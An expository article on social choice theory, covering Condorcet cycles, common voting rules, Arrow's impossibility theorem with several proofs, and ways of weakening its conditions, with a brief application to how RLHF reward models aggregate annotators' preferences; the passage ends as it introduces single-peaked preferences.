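# Arrow's impossibility theorem and the axiomatic method in social choice, as a basis for evaluating AI preference aggregation

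## The problem of combining preferences that conflict

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision or one ranking of the options. Economists, political scientists, philosophers and mathematicians work on it, as have computer scientists since the late 1980s. Elections are the standard example, but the theory also covers a hiring committee, an economist who compares distributions of income, and a company that trains an AI system on the judgments of many people. Its best-known result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one meets a short list of modest-looking conditions.

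The obvious way to choose between two options is to take the one that more people prefer, but this method can fail when there are three. The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) retells a case that the Roman senator Pliny the Younger described in a letter of AD 105. The Senate had to acquit a group of prisoners, banish them or put them to death. Acquittal, which Pliny favoured, had the most supporters but not a majority. A senator who wanted a harsh sentence then withdrew the proposal for death, its supporters backed banishment, and banishment won easily. If the senators had voted on all three proposals at once, with the largest group prevailing, the prisoners would have gone free.

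### Alternatives, rankings and profiles

Most of the field still uses Arrow's framework, which has only a few basic terms. An *alternative* is an option, such as a candidate, a policy, or an AI response. Each voter ranks the alternatives, and the ranking must be complete (the voter can compare any two alternatives) and transitive (a voter who places x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, places x at least as high as z). A *weak* ranking may contain ties, which represent indifference, while a *strict* ranking has none. A *profile* is a list of rankings of the same alternatives, one for each voter.

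A ranking records only the order in which someone prefers the options, not how strongly. Someone who would mildly regret getting y instead of x and someone whom y would ruin both rank x above y. Arrow left out strength of preference on purpose because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he thought nobody could meaningfully say how strong one person's preference must be to offset another person's opposite preference.

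An *aggregation rule* is a function that assigns an outcome to every profile, so its outcomes are fixed before anyone knows what the voters will want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* stresses that the rule is the whole table of inputs and outputs, not the procedure for filling it in, so two procedures that always agree define the same rule. Three voters with strict rankings of three alternatives can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A rule can assign any of 13 weak rankings to each profile, so there are 13^216 possible rules, a number with 241 digits. Most of them are absurd, but there are too many to find the good ones by checking each in turn.

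Rules also differ in what they return. A *social welfare function*, which Arrow studied, returns a collective ranking, possibly with ties. A *social choice function* returns a winner, or several if there is a tie. Some rules return a lottery, which gives each alternative a probability of being chosen. Others return a numerical score for each alternative. Scores determine a ranking, and therefore a winner, but a ranking does not determine the scores. Scores add information about how far apart two alternatives are, and that information also has to be justified.

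### The Condorcet cycle

Pairwise majority is the natural way to extend the two-option method: put x above y whenever more voters rank x above y than y above x. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, found in 1785 that the result need not be a ranking at all. Take three voters and three alternatives:

- Voter 1 ranks A first, then B, then C.
- Voter 2 ranks B first, then C, then A.
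- Voter 3 ranks C first, then A, then B.

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. Transitivity would require the group to prefer A to C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These 2–1 majorities form a cycle, so whichever alternative the group picks, there is another alternative that two of the three voters prefer.

Each of the three voters has a consistent ranking. It is reasonable to expect transitivity from a single voter because one person makes all three comparisons. Here, a different pair of voters forms each majority, and the three pairs need not agree with one another. The same problem can occur in a large electorate. If a third of the population holds each of these rankings, every majority in the cycle consists of two thirds of the population.

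Theorists call an alternative that beats every other one in pairwise majority votes a *Condorcet winner*. The cycle shows that some profiles have none.

### Rules that disagree on the same ballots

Four other rules recur throughout the literature, and unlike pairwise majority they always produce an answer, though sometimes it is a tie.

*Plurality* counts only first places. The *Copeland rule* ranks alternatives by the number of pairwise majority contests they win. The thirteenth-century Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull may already have had it in mind. The *Borda rule*, which the French engineer Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770, gives an alternative one point each time a voter ranks another alternative below it. With three alternatives, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. The *Kemeny rule*, which John Kemeny defined in 1959, returns the ranking (or rankings)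 with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of alternatives that they order differently.

These rules can give different results with only five voters. In one example, three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by 3–2, and B beats C by 5–0. Pairwise majority therefore gives the ranking A, B, C, with no cycle, and A is the Condorcet winner.

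| Rule | A | B | C | Collective ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 3 | 2 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Copeland (contests won) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Borda (points) | 6 | 7 | 2 | B, A, C |

Kemeny's rule counts, for each pair in a ranking, the voters who disagree with its order, and selects the ranking with the lowest total. Two voters disagree with placing A over B, two disagree with placing A over C, and none disagree with placing B over C, so the ranking A, B, C has a total of 4. The ranking B, A, C has a total of 5, and B, C, A has 6. The three rankings that put C above B each total 9 or more, so Kemeny's rule selects A, B, C.

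Only Borda ranks B first. An alternative's Borda score can be computed as the number of votes it receives across all its pairwise contests. B receives 2 against A and 5 against C, for a total of 7, while A receives 3 against each opponent, for a total of 6. (Dividing by the 10 votes available gives each alternative's average share of pairwise support, 70% for B and 60% for A.) Copeland counts a 5–0 victory and a 3–2 victory as one win each. Borda uses the margins, so B's unanimous win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Kemeny also uses the margins but still ranks A first, as the majority result does. Its two leading rankings, A, B, C and B, A, C, both place B over C, so the 5–0 result cannot help to choose between them. The choice depends on the contest between A and B, which A wins.

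A is the first choice of three voters and the last choice of two, while B is nobody's last choice, so it is unclear which should win. Condorcet and Borda disagreed over this kind of case, and the dispute has never been settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which three methods pick three different winners. Plurality elects A, with 8 first places, although the other 13 voters all rank A last. C beats each rival head to head, including B by 11–10. Borda elects B, by 44 points to C's 38, largely because all 21 voters prefer B to the fourth candidate, D. Each winner has a defence, though A's is the weakest.

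### Starting from properties

For a long time people argued about voting by picking a procedure and looking for faults in it. Condorcet, Borda and Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, all worked this way. Dodgson proposed electing the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate who could become one through the fewest swaps of neighbours on the ballots. Arrow instead wrote down properties that an aggregation rule might be required to have, and asked which of all possible rules have them. Theorists call such properties *axioms* and this approach the *axiomatic method*.

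One reason to prefer the axiomatic method is that a procedure can look fair and behave badly. Under plurality with runoff, which France uses to elect its president, the two candidates with the most first places go to a second round unless one of them already has more than half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 17 voters: six rank A over B over C, five C over A over B, four B over C over A, and two B over A over C. A and B have six first places each and C has five, so A meets B in the second round and wins 11–6. Now suppose the last two voters move A from second place to first. A then has eight first places, C five and B four, so B drops out and C beats A 9–8. A loses because it gained support. Someone inspecting the procedure could easily miss this flaw, but would check for it if they started from the axiom that extra support must never hurt a winner.

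The word "axiom" can mislead, because the axioms of social choice are open to doubt, unlike those of geometry, which are supposed to be more or less beyond it. Arrow called his own conditions "value judgments" which "express the doctrines of citizens' sovereignty and rationality in a very general form". People can reject a value judgment, so a rule that violates an axiom is defective only to those who accept the axiom. The mathematics shows which other axioms, and which rules, one must give up to keep a given axiom.

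The simplest result of the axiomatic method is a counterexample, a single profile on which a rule breaks an axiom. The five-voter profile proves that Borda violates the requirement to elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. One profile is enough because an axiom applies to every profile. A counterexample does not show how often the violation would occur among real voters.

A characterisation is a proof that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a set of axioms. The mathematician Kenneth May proved an early one in 1952, for votes between two alternatives. He required a rule to give a result for every possible profile, to treat all voters alike (*anonymity*), to treat both alternatives alike (*neutrality*), and to respond to support (*responsiveness*): if some voters switch to an alternative that was winning or tied, it must win. Majority rule is the only rule that meets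 all four requirements. Anonymity means that only the number of votes for each alternative matters. If the votes divide equally, neutrality forces a tie. Suppose that x has more votes than y but the rule declares a tie or elects y. If the two vote totals are exchanged, neutrality requires x to tie or win with the smaller total. If voters then switch from y to x until x has its larger total back, responsiveness requires x to win, which contradicts the supposition.

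One should also check that every axiom in such a theorem is needed. Thomson (2001) discusses this independence of the axioms in his guide to the method, *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*. This is easy to check for May's theorem. A dictatorship, in which one voter's ballot decides, violates only anonymity. A rule that changes the status quo only on a two-thirds vote violates only neutrality. A rule that requires two thirds for either side to win, and otherwise declares a tie, violates only responsiveness.

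The third kind of result is an impossibility, which shows that no rule satisfies the whole list. Arrow's theorem is the famous case, but the three-voter cycle already yields a small one. Suppose we rename its alternatives so that A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A. This gives the same three ballots, cast by different voters. A rule that treats voters alike must return the same outcome as before, and a rule that treats alternatives alike must return the renamed outcome. If A had won alone, for example, the first requirement would make A the sole winner again, while the second would make B the sole winner. So no rule that always names a single winner can treat both voters and alternatives equally on this profile, and any rule must allow a tie, use a lottery, or favour some voter or alternative.

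### Error and disagreement

Voting can also be a way to discover a fact. Llull, writing about how a convent should elect its abbess, thought that the votes would reveal who was truly the best candidate. When there is such a fact to find, disagreement means that some voters are mistaken, and adding voters can help. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if each juror is independently right with the same probability above one half, a majority is right more often than a single juror, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. With jurors who are right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. When people want different things, more voters give a better estimate of how many hold each view but don't settle what to do about the disagreement. Preferences are *genuinely heterogeneous* when people disagree because they value different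 things, and would go on disagreeing even if nobody made a mistake.

The distinction matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a *reward model* that scores every response, then train the language model to produce high-scoring ones. Fitting the reward model turns many people's preferences into one score per response, so it is an aggregation rule, whether or not anyone chose it as one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the usual approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. This is harmless where annotators largely agree. But if one values bluntness and another tact, there is no common truth to recover, and the scores determine which preference the language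 model is trained to satisfy.

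## Arrow's theorem and its proof

The Condorcet cycle is a fault of one rule, pairwise majority, but Arrow's theorem limits what other rules can achieve. Theorists now usually state the theorem with five conditions, in a form that became standard after Arrow revised his own list in 1963.

### The five conditions

There are n people, where n is finite. The notation x Rᵢ y means that person i ranks x at least as high as y, and x Pᵢ y means that person i strictly prefers x to y. A rule f takes the profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) and returns a collective relation R, whose strict part is P.

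- *Unrestricted domain*: f returns a result for every list of n weak rankings of the alternatives. The rule must cope with whatever preferences people turn out to have.
- *Social ordering*: R is always complete and transitive. The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Unanimity*: if x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y. When everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the collective ranking.
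- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA): if every person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, then f ranks x against y the same way in both.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person k such that, for all x and y and in every profile, x P y whenever x Pₖ y.

Arrow's theorem states that if there are at least three alternatives and finitely many people, no rule meets all five conditions. Equivalently, any rule that meets the four conditions other than non-dictatorship has a dictator.

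Unrestricted domain concerns the variety of preferences over a fixed set of alternatives. Arrow required it because we choose the rule before we know what people want. IIA compares the results of one rule on two different profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the three-voter cycle (ABC, BCA, CAB) and a second profile in which the same voters submit BAC, CAB and BCA. Each voter ranks A against C the same way in both profiles, so a rule that satisfies IIA must also rank A against C the same way in both, even though B has moved on every ballot.

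A dictator in Arrow's sense is someone whose strict preferences always match the collective ones, even if that person has no power. The encyclopedia's example is Zelig, a committee member who has no opinions of his own and copies whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that votes by pairwise majority, Zelig and his neighbour always outvote the third member, so Zelig is technically a dictator. An unrestricted domain excludes cases like this because it includes profiles in which everyone else opposes the dictator, and the dictator still prevails. Other people can affect the result only where the dictator is indifferent.

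Three alternatives have 13 weak rankings, of which six have no ties, six tie exactly two alternatives, and one ties all three. If ballots may contain ties, three voters can produce 13³ = 2,197 different profiles, and a rule with an unrestricted domain must return a result for every one.

### Shrinking a decisive group

The classic proof uses decisive groups. A group is *decisive* if, whenever all its members strictly prefer one alternative to another, the first is ranked above the second collectively, whatever anyone else prefers. A dictator is someone who is decisive alone. The proof assumes that f meets unrestricted domain, social ordering, unanimity and IIA, then starts with a decisive group that contains everyone and shrinks it to a single person.

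Step 1. The group of all n people is decisive. This is the unanimity condition in other words.

Step 2. A group that prevails on one pair against universal opposition is decisive on every pair. Suppose group G prevails on x over y, meaning that the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all of G prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Take any third alternative z and consider these ballots, which unrestricted domain allows:

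- Members of G rank x over y over z.
- Everyone else puts y above both x and z, and ranks x against z in any way they like.

The collective ranking puts x above y because G prevails on that pair. It puts y above z by unanimity, since all n people rank y above z. Transitivity then puts x above z. By IIA, this result depends only on how people rank x against z, and the people outside G could rank those two either way. So whenever everyone in G ranks x above z, the collective ranking does too, however the others rank them.

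A similar profile replaces x instead of y. Let G rank z over x over y, while everyone else puts x below both z and y. Unanimity gives z above x, and G secures x above y, so z finishes above y. Therefore, if G can secure one alternative above another, we can replace either one with a third, and repeated replacements reach every other pair. For example, x over y leads to x over z, then to y over z, then to y over x.

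Step 3. Every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Split the group into two parts, each with at least one member, and consider these ballots:

- Part one ranks x over y over z.
- Part two ranks y over z over x.
- Everyone else ranks z over x over y.

The whole group prefers y to z, so the collective ranking puts y above z. Because R is complete, either x is above z or z is at least as high as x. If x is above z, part one has prevailed alone, since nobody outside it prefers x to z. If z is at least as high as x, y is above x by transitivity, and part two has prevailed alone, since nobody outside it prefers y to x. By IIA, the part that prevailed also prevails in every other profile where people divide over that pair in the same way. By Step 2, that part is decisive on every pair.

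Step 4. Repeating step 3 on the smaller group eventually leaves one person who is decisive alone, because the number of people is finite. That person is a dictator, so f violates non-dictatorship, which completes the proof.

The ballots in step 3 form a Condorcet cycle, with groups in place of single voters. Pairwise majority among three people shows what happens without the social ordering condition. Any two of the three are decisive, and when those two split as in step 3, majority rule ranks x above y, y above z and z above x, so neither of them prevails alone. A rule that must return a ranking has to drop one of these results. It cannot drop y above z, because the decisive group prefers y to z, and dropping either of the others lets one part of that group prevail over everyone else.

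The proof does not assume that f favours anyone. If a group's preference between two alternatives prevails in one profile, IIA makes it prevail in every profile where each voter ranks that pair the same way, and transitivity extends the group's power to the other pairs.

### Pivotal voters and contradictory profiles

According to *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni 2024), most proofs of the theorem use one of two strategies. Arrow's strategy was to shrink a decisive group. The other, which Salvador Barberà introduced in 1980, is to find a pivotal voter, whose change of ballot changes the collective ranking, and show that this voter is a dictator. *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos 2005) shortened the argument by looking for a voter who can move an alternative from the bottom of the collective ranking to the top.

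His proof begins with a lemma. If every voter ranks alternative b either first or last, the collective ranking must also put b first or last, even if the voters divide equally. Suppose instead that the collective ranking puts some a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as some c. Now suppose every voter moves c above a. Since b is first or last on each ballot, they can do this without changing how they rank b against a or c. By IIA, a is still collectively ranked at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, so a is at least as high as c. But every voter now prefers c to a, so unanimity requires c to be ranked above a, which is a contradiction.

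Suppose every ballot starts with b last, so b is also last in the collective ranking. The voters then move b from last to first, one after another. Once all of them have moved it, unanimity puts b first, so some voter V must be the first whose move lifts b off the bottom. By the lemma, that move takes b straight to the top.

V dictates the result for any two alternatives a and c other than b. Suppose V prefers a to c, and let V rank a over b over c. Let the voters who moved b before V rank it first, and those who had yet to move it rank it last, with a and c in any order. Everyone ranks a against b as they did just before V's move, when b was last in the social ranking, so society ranks a above b. Everyone ranks b against c as they did just after V's move, when b was first in the social ranking, so society ranks b above c. By transitivity, society ranks a above c. By IIA, this result depends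 only on how voters rank a against c, so it holds wherever they place b.

We still have to show that V also dictates pairs that include b. The same argument with c in place of b gives a voter who dictates every pair without c, including a and b. V's move changed the collective ranking of a and b while every other ballot stayed the same. A different dictator over that pair would have prevented the change, so the dictator is V.

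D'Antoni proves the theorem by looking for a cycle in the collective preference rather than for a dictator. He considers only strict preferences over three alternatives, and describes each ranking by the answers to three questions: is x better than y, is y better than z, and is z better than x? Six of the eight combinations of answers are the six strict rankings. The other two, all yes and all no, are cycles. Under IIA, the collective answer to each question depends only on which people answer yes to it.

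Suppose group M answers yes to one question and no to a second, everyone else does the reverse, and all agree on the third. Each person has given both a yes and a no, so every ballot is a proper ranking. If everyone says yes to the third question, unanimity makes the collective answer yes, so the other two collective answers cannot both be yes. If everyone says no, the other two cannot both be no. So M wins on the first question exactly when everyone else loses on the second. Varying the questions shows that the same groups win on all three.

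With three people, these restrictions leave only eight candidate rules, out of more than 10^168 ways to assign a strict ranking to each strict profile. Three are dictatorships, one is majority rule, and one is minority rule, under which a lone dissenter always wins. Each of the remaining three reverses one particular person's preference unless everyone agrees. D'Antoni gives a profile on which each of the five non-dictatorial rules produces a cycle.

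With six people there are already more than two billion possibilities to check, so the general proof needs another method. D'Antoni takes a winning group that contains no smaller winning group. If it has two or more members, split it into parts B and C. Neither part wins by itself, so everyone outside B forms a winning group, and so does everyone outside C. Suppose B ranks x over y over z, C ranks z over x over y, and everyone else ranks y over z over x. Then B and C together secure x over y, everyone except C secures y over z, and everyone except B secures z over x, which completes a cycle. For example, under majority rule among seven people, the smallest winning groups have four members. Splitting one into two pairs gives a cycle in which x beats y by 4–3, y beats z by 5–2 and z beats x by 5–2.

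If the smallest winning group is a single person who is not a dictator, some winning group must exclude that person. Let the single person rank z over x over y, the other group y over z over x, and everyone else z over y over x. The single person secures x over y, the other group secures y over z, and everyone prefers z to x, so the social preference is again a cycle.

This proof makes precise the common remark that Arrow generalised Condorcet, and it shows how to find a profile on which a given rule fails. It assumes strict preferences, but *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends the method to ballots with ties. The paper also proves that any rule that meets every condition except transitivity produces, on some profile, a cycle through all the alternatives. This is worse than a cycle among three alternatives, which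 could still leave a fourth that the group prefers to all the others.

### Dropping one condition

No rule meets all five conditions, but any four can be met together. For three or more people, each row of the table gives a rule that violates one condition and meets the other four.

| Condition violated | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Pairwise majority, only on profiles where it gives a ranking |
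| Social ordering | Pairwise majority, on every profile |
| Unanimity | The same fixed ranking for every profile |
| IIA | The Borda rule |
| Non-dictatorship | Whatever ranking person 1 submits |

Pairwise majority satisfies IIA because it counts only how people rank x against y, and it satisfies unanimity because a unanimous preference is also a majority preference. It also satisfies social ordering if we leave it undefined for profiles where majority preferences don't form an ordering. Such profiles never arise in some natural circumstances, for instance when voters judge all the options by their place on a single left–right scale.

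A rule that returns the same ranking whatever the voters prefer has no dictator and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it can contradict a preference that everyone shares. The same is true of a rule that reverses person 1's ballot.

Borda violates IIA. In the earlier example, three voters rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A, so Borda puts B ahead of A by 7 points to 6. If the two voters move C to last place, so that they rank B over A over C, A leads B by 8 to 7. The collective ranking of A and B has reversed, even though no voter has changed their ranking of the two. Many critics regard this as a reason to reject IIA and keep Borda.

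The theorem also needs at least three alternatives. With only two, majority rule meets all five conditions, and steps 2 and 3 of the proof do not apply because each uses a third alternative.

### From the 1950 article to the 1963 edition

Arrow worked out the theorem as a graduate student and first published it in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), a year before his book. The paper begins with three people who must choose among disarmament, cold war and hot war, and whose majority preferences form a cycle. Arrow thought such cycles were more than a curiosity, and cited recent Congressional proposals on federal aid to education, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

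Arrow wrote mainly for economists, who had a different method of ranking outcomes. Under Nicholas Kaldor's compensation principle, one economic state is better than another if the people who gain from it could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. Tibor Scitovszky had shown that this test can rank x above y and also y above x. Arrow saw the same failure in voting and in the compensation test, and set out to prove that it was general.

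The book *Social Choice and Individual Values* followed in 1951, with a list of conditions that differs from the modern one. Arrow made social ordering part of the definition of a social welfare function rather than a separate condition. In place of unanimity, he required that an alternative not fall in the collective ranking when it rises on people's ballots, and that no collective preference hold regardless of what people want. He stated IIA as a condition on choices, under which the choice from a set of available alternatives should depend only on how people rank the members of that set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* point out that his phrase "a given environment" could mean one particular set or every set. The theorem requires it to mean every set, including every pair.

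The 1951 version also contained an error. Arrow required a full range of preferences over only one set of three alternatives, although there might be others. In 1957 the mathematician Julian Blau showed that the theorem was false in that form. The proof establishes a dictator over those three, but if preferences over the other alternatives are limited, that person's power need not extend to them. The remedy was to require a full range of preferences over all the alternatives, which is the modern condition of unrestricted domain. (Weaker conditions on the domain also suffice, but they are more complicated to state.)

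Arrow made the repair in the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (Arrow, 1963), replacing his two older requirements with unanimity. He explained in the preface that he had left the original text unchanged and put his later thinking into an appended commentary, so the main text still contains the conditions that Blau corrected. Others had started to rework the proof well before this. Cato (2013), in *Alternative proofs of Arrow's general possibility theorem*, traces the practice to an article that Inada published in 1954.

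### Proofs checked by computer

People have reworked the proof of Arrow's theorem for seventy years. In the 1970s the logician Richard Routley claimed that the standard proofs were invalid, but few people took notice. Computer scientists have since verified the theorem in two quite different ways.

Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, reduced Arrow's theorem to a case small enough for a machine to search. They proved two lemmas by hand for strict rankings. The first shows that if a non-dictatorial rule satisfies unanimity and IIA for four or more alternatives, then such a rule also exists for one alternative fewer. To construct it, they put one alternative last on every ballot, apply the original rule, and delete that alternative from the result. The second shows that if such a rule exists for three or more people, we can get one for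 a smaller group by making one person always copy another. The main step in both proofs is to show that the alternative, or the people, can be chosen so that the new rule has no dictator. Together the lemmas imply that if the theorem holds for two people and three alternatives, it holds for all larger finite cases.

Two people with strict rankings of three alternatives can submit 36 profiles, so there are 6^36 possible rules, or about 10^28. Tang and Lin's program avoided listing them all by assigning a result to one profile at a time and backtracking as soon as a partial assignment broke unanimity or IIA. In less than a second, it found that only the two dictatorships satisfy both conditions. As a second check, Tang and Lin translated the conditions, including non-dictatorship, into logical formulas. A SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together,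 confirmed that these cannot.

The computer handled only the smallest case here, and the step from that case to the general theorem still relies on a proof by hand. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (2009), Nipkow had the whole argument checked by computer. He encoded two of Geanakoplos's proofs in Isabelle, a proof assistant that accepts a step only if it follows by explicit rules of logic. The pivotal-voter proof took 350 lines, plus about 100 lines of preliminary lemmas, compared with a page and a half in the original.

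Nipkow found no errors in the pivotal-voter proof, but two of its steps needed more detail. One was the claim, in the lemma about first and last places, that if b is neither first nor last by itself, there are different alternatives a and c with a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c. This is less obvious when b merely ties with a single alternative, and the Isabelle proof took about 20 lines. He also checked a second proof, which uses neutrality, the property that a rule treats every pair of alternatives in the same way. He found missing cases in several published versions of that proof and succeeded only with the revised text of 2005. All these gaps were in the write-ups, and none threatened the theorem. In *Formalizing Arrow's theorem*, Wiedijk independently encoded a proof in another system, Mizar.

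All of these proofs began with a human argument. Umberto Grandi and Ulle Endriss tried to make a theorem prover generate proofs automatically, but according to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), they failed in all but minimal cases.

### Infinitely many people

Nipkow's work also showed that the neutrality proof works without Geanakoplos's assumption that the set of alternatives is finite. The theorem does, however, need a finite set of people. Peter Fishburn showed in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem: Concise Proof and Infinite Voters* (1970) that a rule can meet all five conditions when there are infinitely many people.

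With infinitely many voters, the proof through decisive groups fails at step 4. Steps 1 to 3 still hold, so every decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. But if the group is infinite, we can keep picking smaller decisive groups forever without reaching a single person.

To construct such a rule, number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and declare some groups decisive in such a way that:

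- of any group and the group of everyone outside it, exactly one is decisive;
- any group that contains a decisive group is decisive;
- the people who belong to both of two decisive groups themselves form a decisive group;
- no single person is decisive.

Mathematicians call such a collection of groups a free ultrafilter. The social ranking places x at least as high as y exactly when the people who do so form a decisive group. This ranking is transitive because if one decisive group places x at least as high as y and another places y at least as high as z, the people in both groups place x at least as high as z, and they too form a decisive group. It is complete because if the people who place x at least as high as y are not decisive, everyone else is, and they all prefer y to x. Unanimity holds because the group of everyone is decisive, and IIA holds because the social ranking of x and y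 depends only on how people rank those two. No one is a dictator, because for any person, everyone else forms a decisive group and can overrule that person.

The rule is hardly democratic. No finite group is decisive, however large. If we split the population into odd-numbered and even-numbered people, exactly one half is decisive, and the same is true each time we split the decisive half again. Nobody can write the rule down either, because the proof that a free ultrafilter exists relies on the axiom of choice and does not show which half is decisive. *Arrow's Theorem, Many Agents, and Invisible Dictators* (1972), by Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann, treats the population as a continuum and shows that some decisive groups make up an arbitrarily small share of it. For any finite electorate, even one of billions, step 4 ends and the theorem applies.

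## Relaxing the collective ranking or restricting the preferences

Two of Arrow's conditions seem easier to give up than the others. Social ordering requires a full collective ranking, even though the group may only need to make a choice. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to work for preferences that perhaps nobody holds.

### Must a society be rational?

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied the idea of individual rationality to collective choice. A society is not a person, he argued, so a cycle among its majorities need not be irrational. The political scientist Nicholas Miller later argued that cycles even have a benefit, because no majority can dominate a minority for long if some other majority can always overturn its decisions.

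Arrow replied in his 1963 edition with a new reason for transitivity, arguing that without it a group's choice can depend on the path by which the group reaches it. Charles Plott developed the idea in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Plott considered groups that divide the alternatives into smaller sets, choose from each set, and then choose among the winners. A procedure is *path independent* if the final choice is the same however the group makes the first division. Pairwise majority fails this test on the three-voter cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so whoever sets the agenda can decide the result. If the group starts with the sets {A, B} and {B, C}, the winners are A and B, and A wins the final vote. If it starts with {A, C} and {B, C}, the winners are C and B, and B wins the final vote.

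Plott also found that path independence requires less than a full ranking. A collective preference that is complete and *quasi-transitive* is enough, meaning that strict preference is transitive but indifference may not be. Individuals can have preferences like this too. Someone may be unable to taste the difference between one spoonful of sugar and one and a half, or between one and a half and two, and still prefer one spoonful to two.

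Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that a rule can meet this weaker requirement along with all of Arrow's other conditions. His rule ranks x above y if at least one person prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x. If neither option ranks above the other, they tie. Suppose one person ranks x over z over y and another ranks y over x over z. Both prefer x to z, so x is above z. They disagree about the other two pairs, so y ties with both x and z. The group can still choose x or y, even though these results do not form a ranking. Sen did not expect many people to find the rule attractive, since a single objector can turn any preference into a tie.

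### Oligarchies and vetoes

Every other rule of this kind has a similar defect. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, a paper he had written in 1969, proved that any rule that is quasi-transitive and meets Arrow's remaining conditions is a *liberum veto oligarchy*. There is one group of people, the oligarchs, who get their way whenever they all strictly prefer x to y. If one oligarch prefers x to y and another prefers y to x, the result is a tie. (The liberum veto allowed any single deputy to block the parliament of the old Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth.)

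The decisive groups from the proof of Arrow's theorem explain why. Steps 1 and 2 of that proof use only the transitivity of strict preference, so they still hold. Step 3 fails, because x and z can now tie, and then neither part of the divided group has prevailed. But we can show that the overlap of any two decisive groups G and H is also decisive. Consider these ballots:

- People in both groups rank x over y over z.
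- People only in G rank z over x over y.
- People only in H rank y over z over x.
- Everyone else ranks z over y over x.

G secures x over y and H secures y over z, so the collective preference puts x above z. Only the people in both groups prefer x to z, so by IIA and step 2 they are decisive on every pair. The groups must overlap, since otherwise everyone would prefer z to x and unanimity would be violated. With finitely many voters, we can keep taking overlaps until we reach a smallest decisive group. Its members belong to every decisive group and are the oligarchs.

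Each oligarch has a veto. Suppose an oligarch prefers x to y but the collective preference puts y above x. Let the oligarch rank x over z over y, and let everyone else put z above both x and y without changing how they rank x against y. Everyone prefers z to y, so z is above y, and y is still above x, so z is above x. The others have now prevailed against the oligarch, so by step 2 they are a decisive group, which contradicts the fact that every decisive group contains the oligarch.

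An oligarchy can have a single member, as in a dictatorship, or include every voter, as in Sen's rule. If a rule treats all voters alike, its oligarchy must include everyone, so a vote of 99 to 1 is a tie.

We can weaken the ordering condition further and require only *acyclicity*, meaning that strict preference has no cycles. Any finite set then still contains an alternative that no other beats, and some reasonable rules meet the condition. Suppose seven people rank three alternatives, and x is above y only if at least five of them prefer x to y. A cycle would need five votes for each of its three links, or 15 in all. Each ballot can agree with at most two of the links, so seven ballots supply at most 14 votes. The rule is therefore acyclic, and nobody has a veto.

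But the required majority grows with the number of alternatives. For seven people, the same calculation requires six votes when there are four to six alternatives and all seven votes when there are seven or more, so everyone has a veto again. Other acyclic rules face a similar limit. Blair and Pollak (1982) proved in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* that when there are more alternatives than people, an acyclic rule that meets unrestricted domain, IIA and unanimity must let someone veto at least a certain number of the pairwise decisions.

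The five-vote rule also does not respond to small changes in support, so 4–3 in favour of x and 4–3 in favour of y are both ties. Kenneth May's characterisation of majority rule excluded this by requiring that any shift of support break a tie. According to *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977), Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that an acyclic rule satisfying this requirement, unanimity and IIA gives at least one person a veto over every pairwise decision. Whenever that person prefers x to y, the collective preference ranks x at least as high as y.

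Weakening transitivity is therefore a poor way around Arrow's theorem for groups that want to treat everyone equally and make decisions without requiring unanimity. In another paper, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), Gibbard traces the difficulty to the combination of independence with a requirement he calls fixity, which is that one collective preference relation governs the group's choices whatever options are available. All the rules in this part of the theory keep fixity and differ only in how consistent the relation must be.

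### Preferences along a line

The other approach keeps the collective ranking and limits the profiles that the rule must handle. Suppose the alternatives have a natural order, such as from the smallest budget to the largest, or from left to right. A voter's preferences are *single-peaked* if the voter has a favourite and likes the other alternatives less the further they are from it in either direction. A profile is single-peaked if every voter's preferences are single-peaked along the same order. Voters can still disagree completely about which alternative is best.

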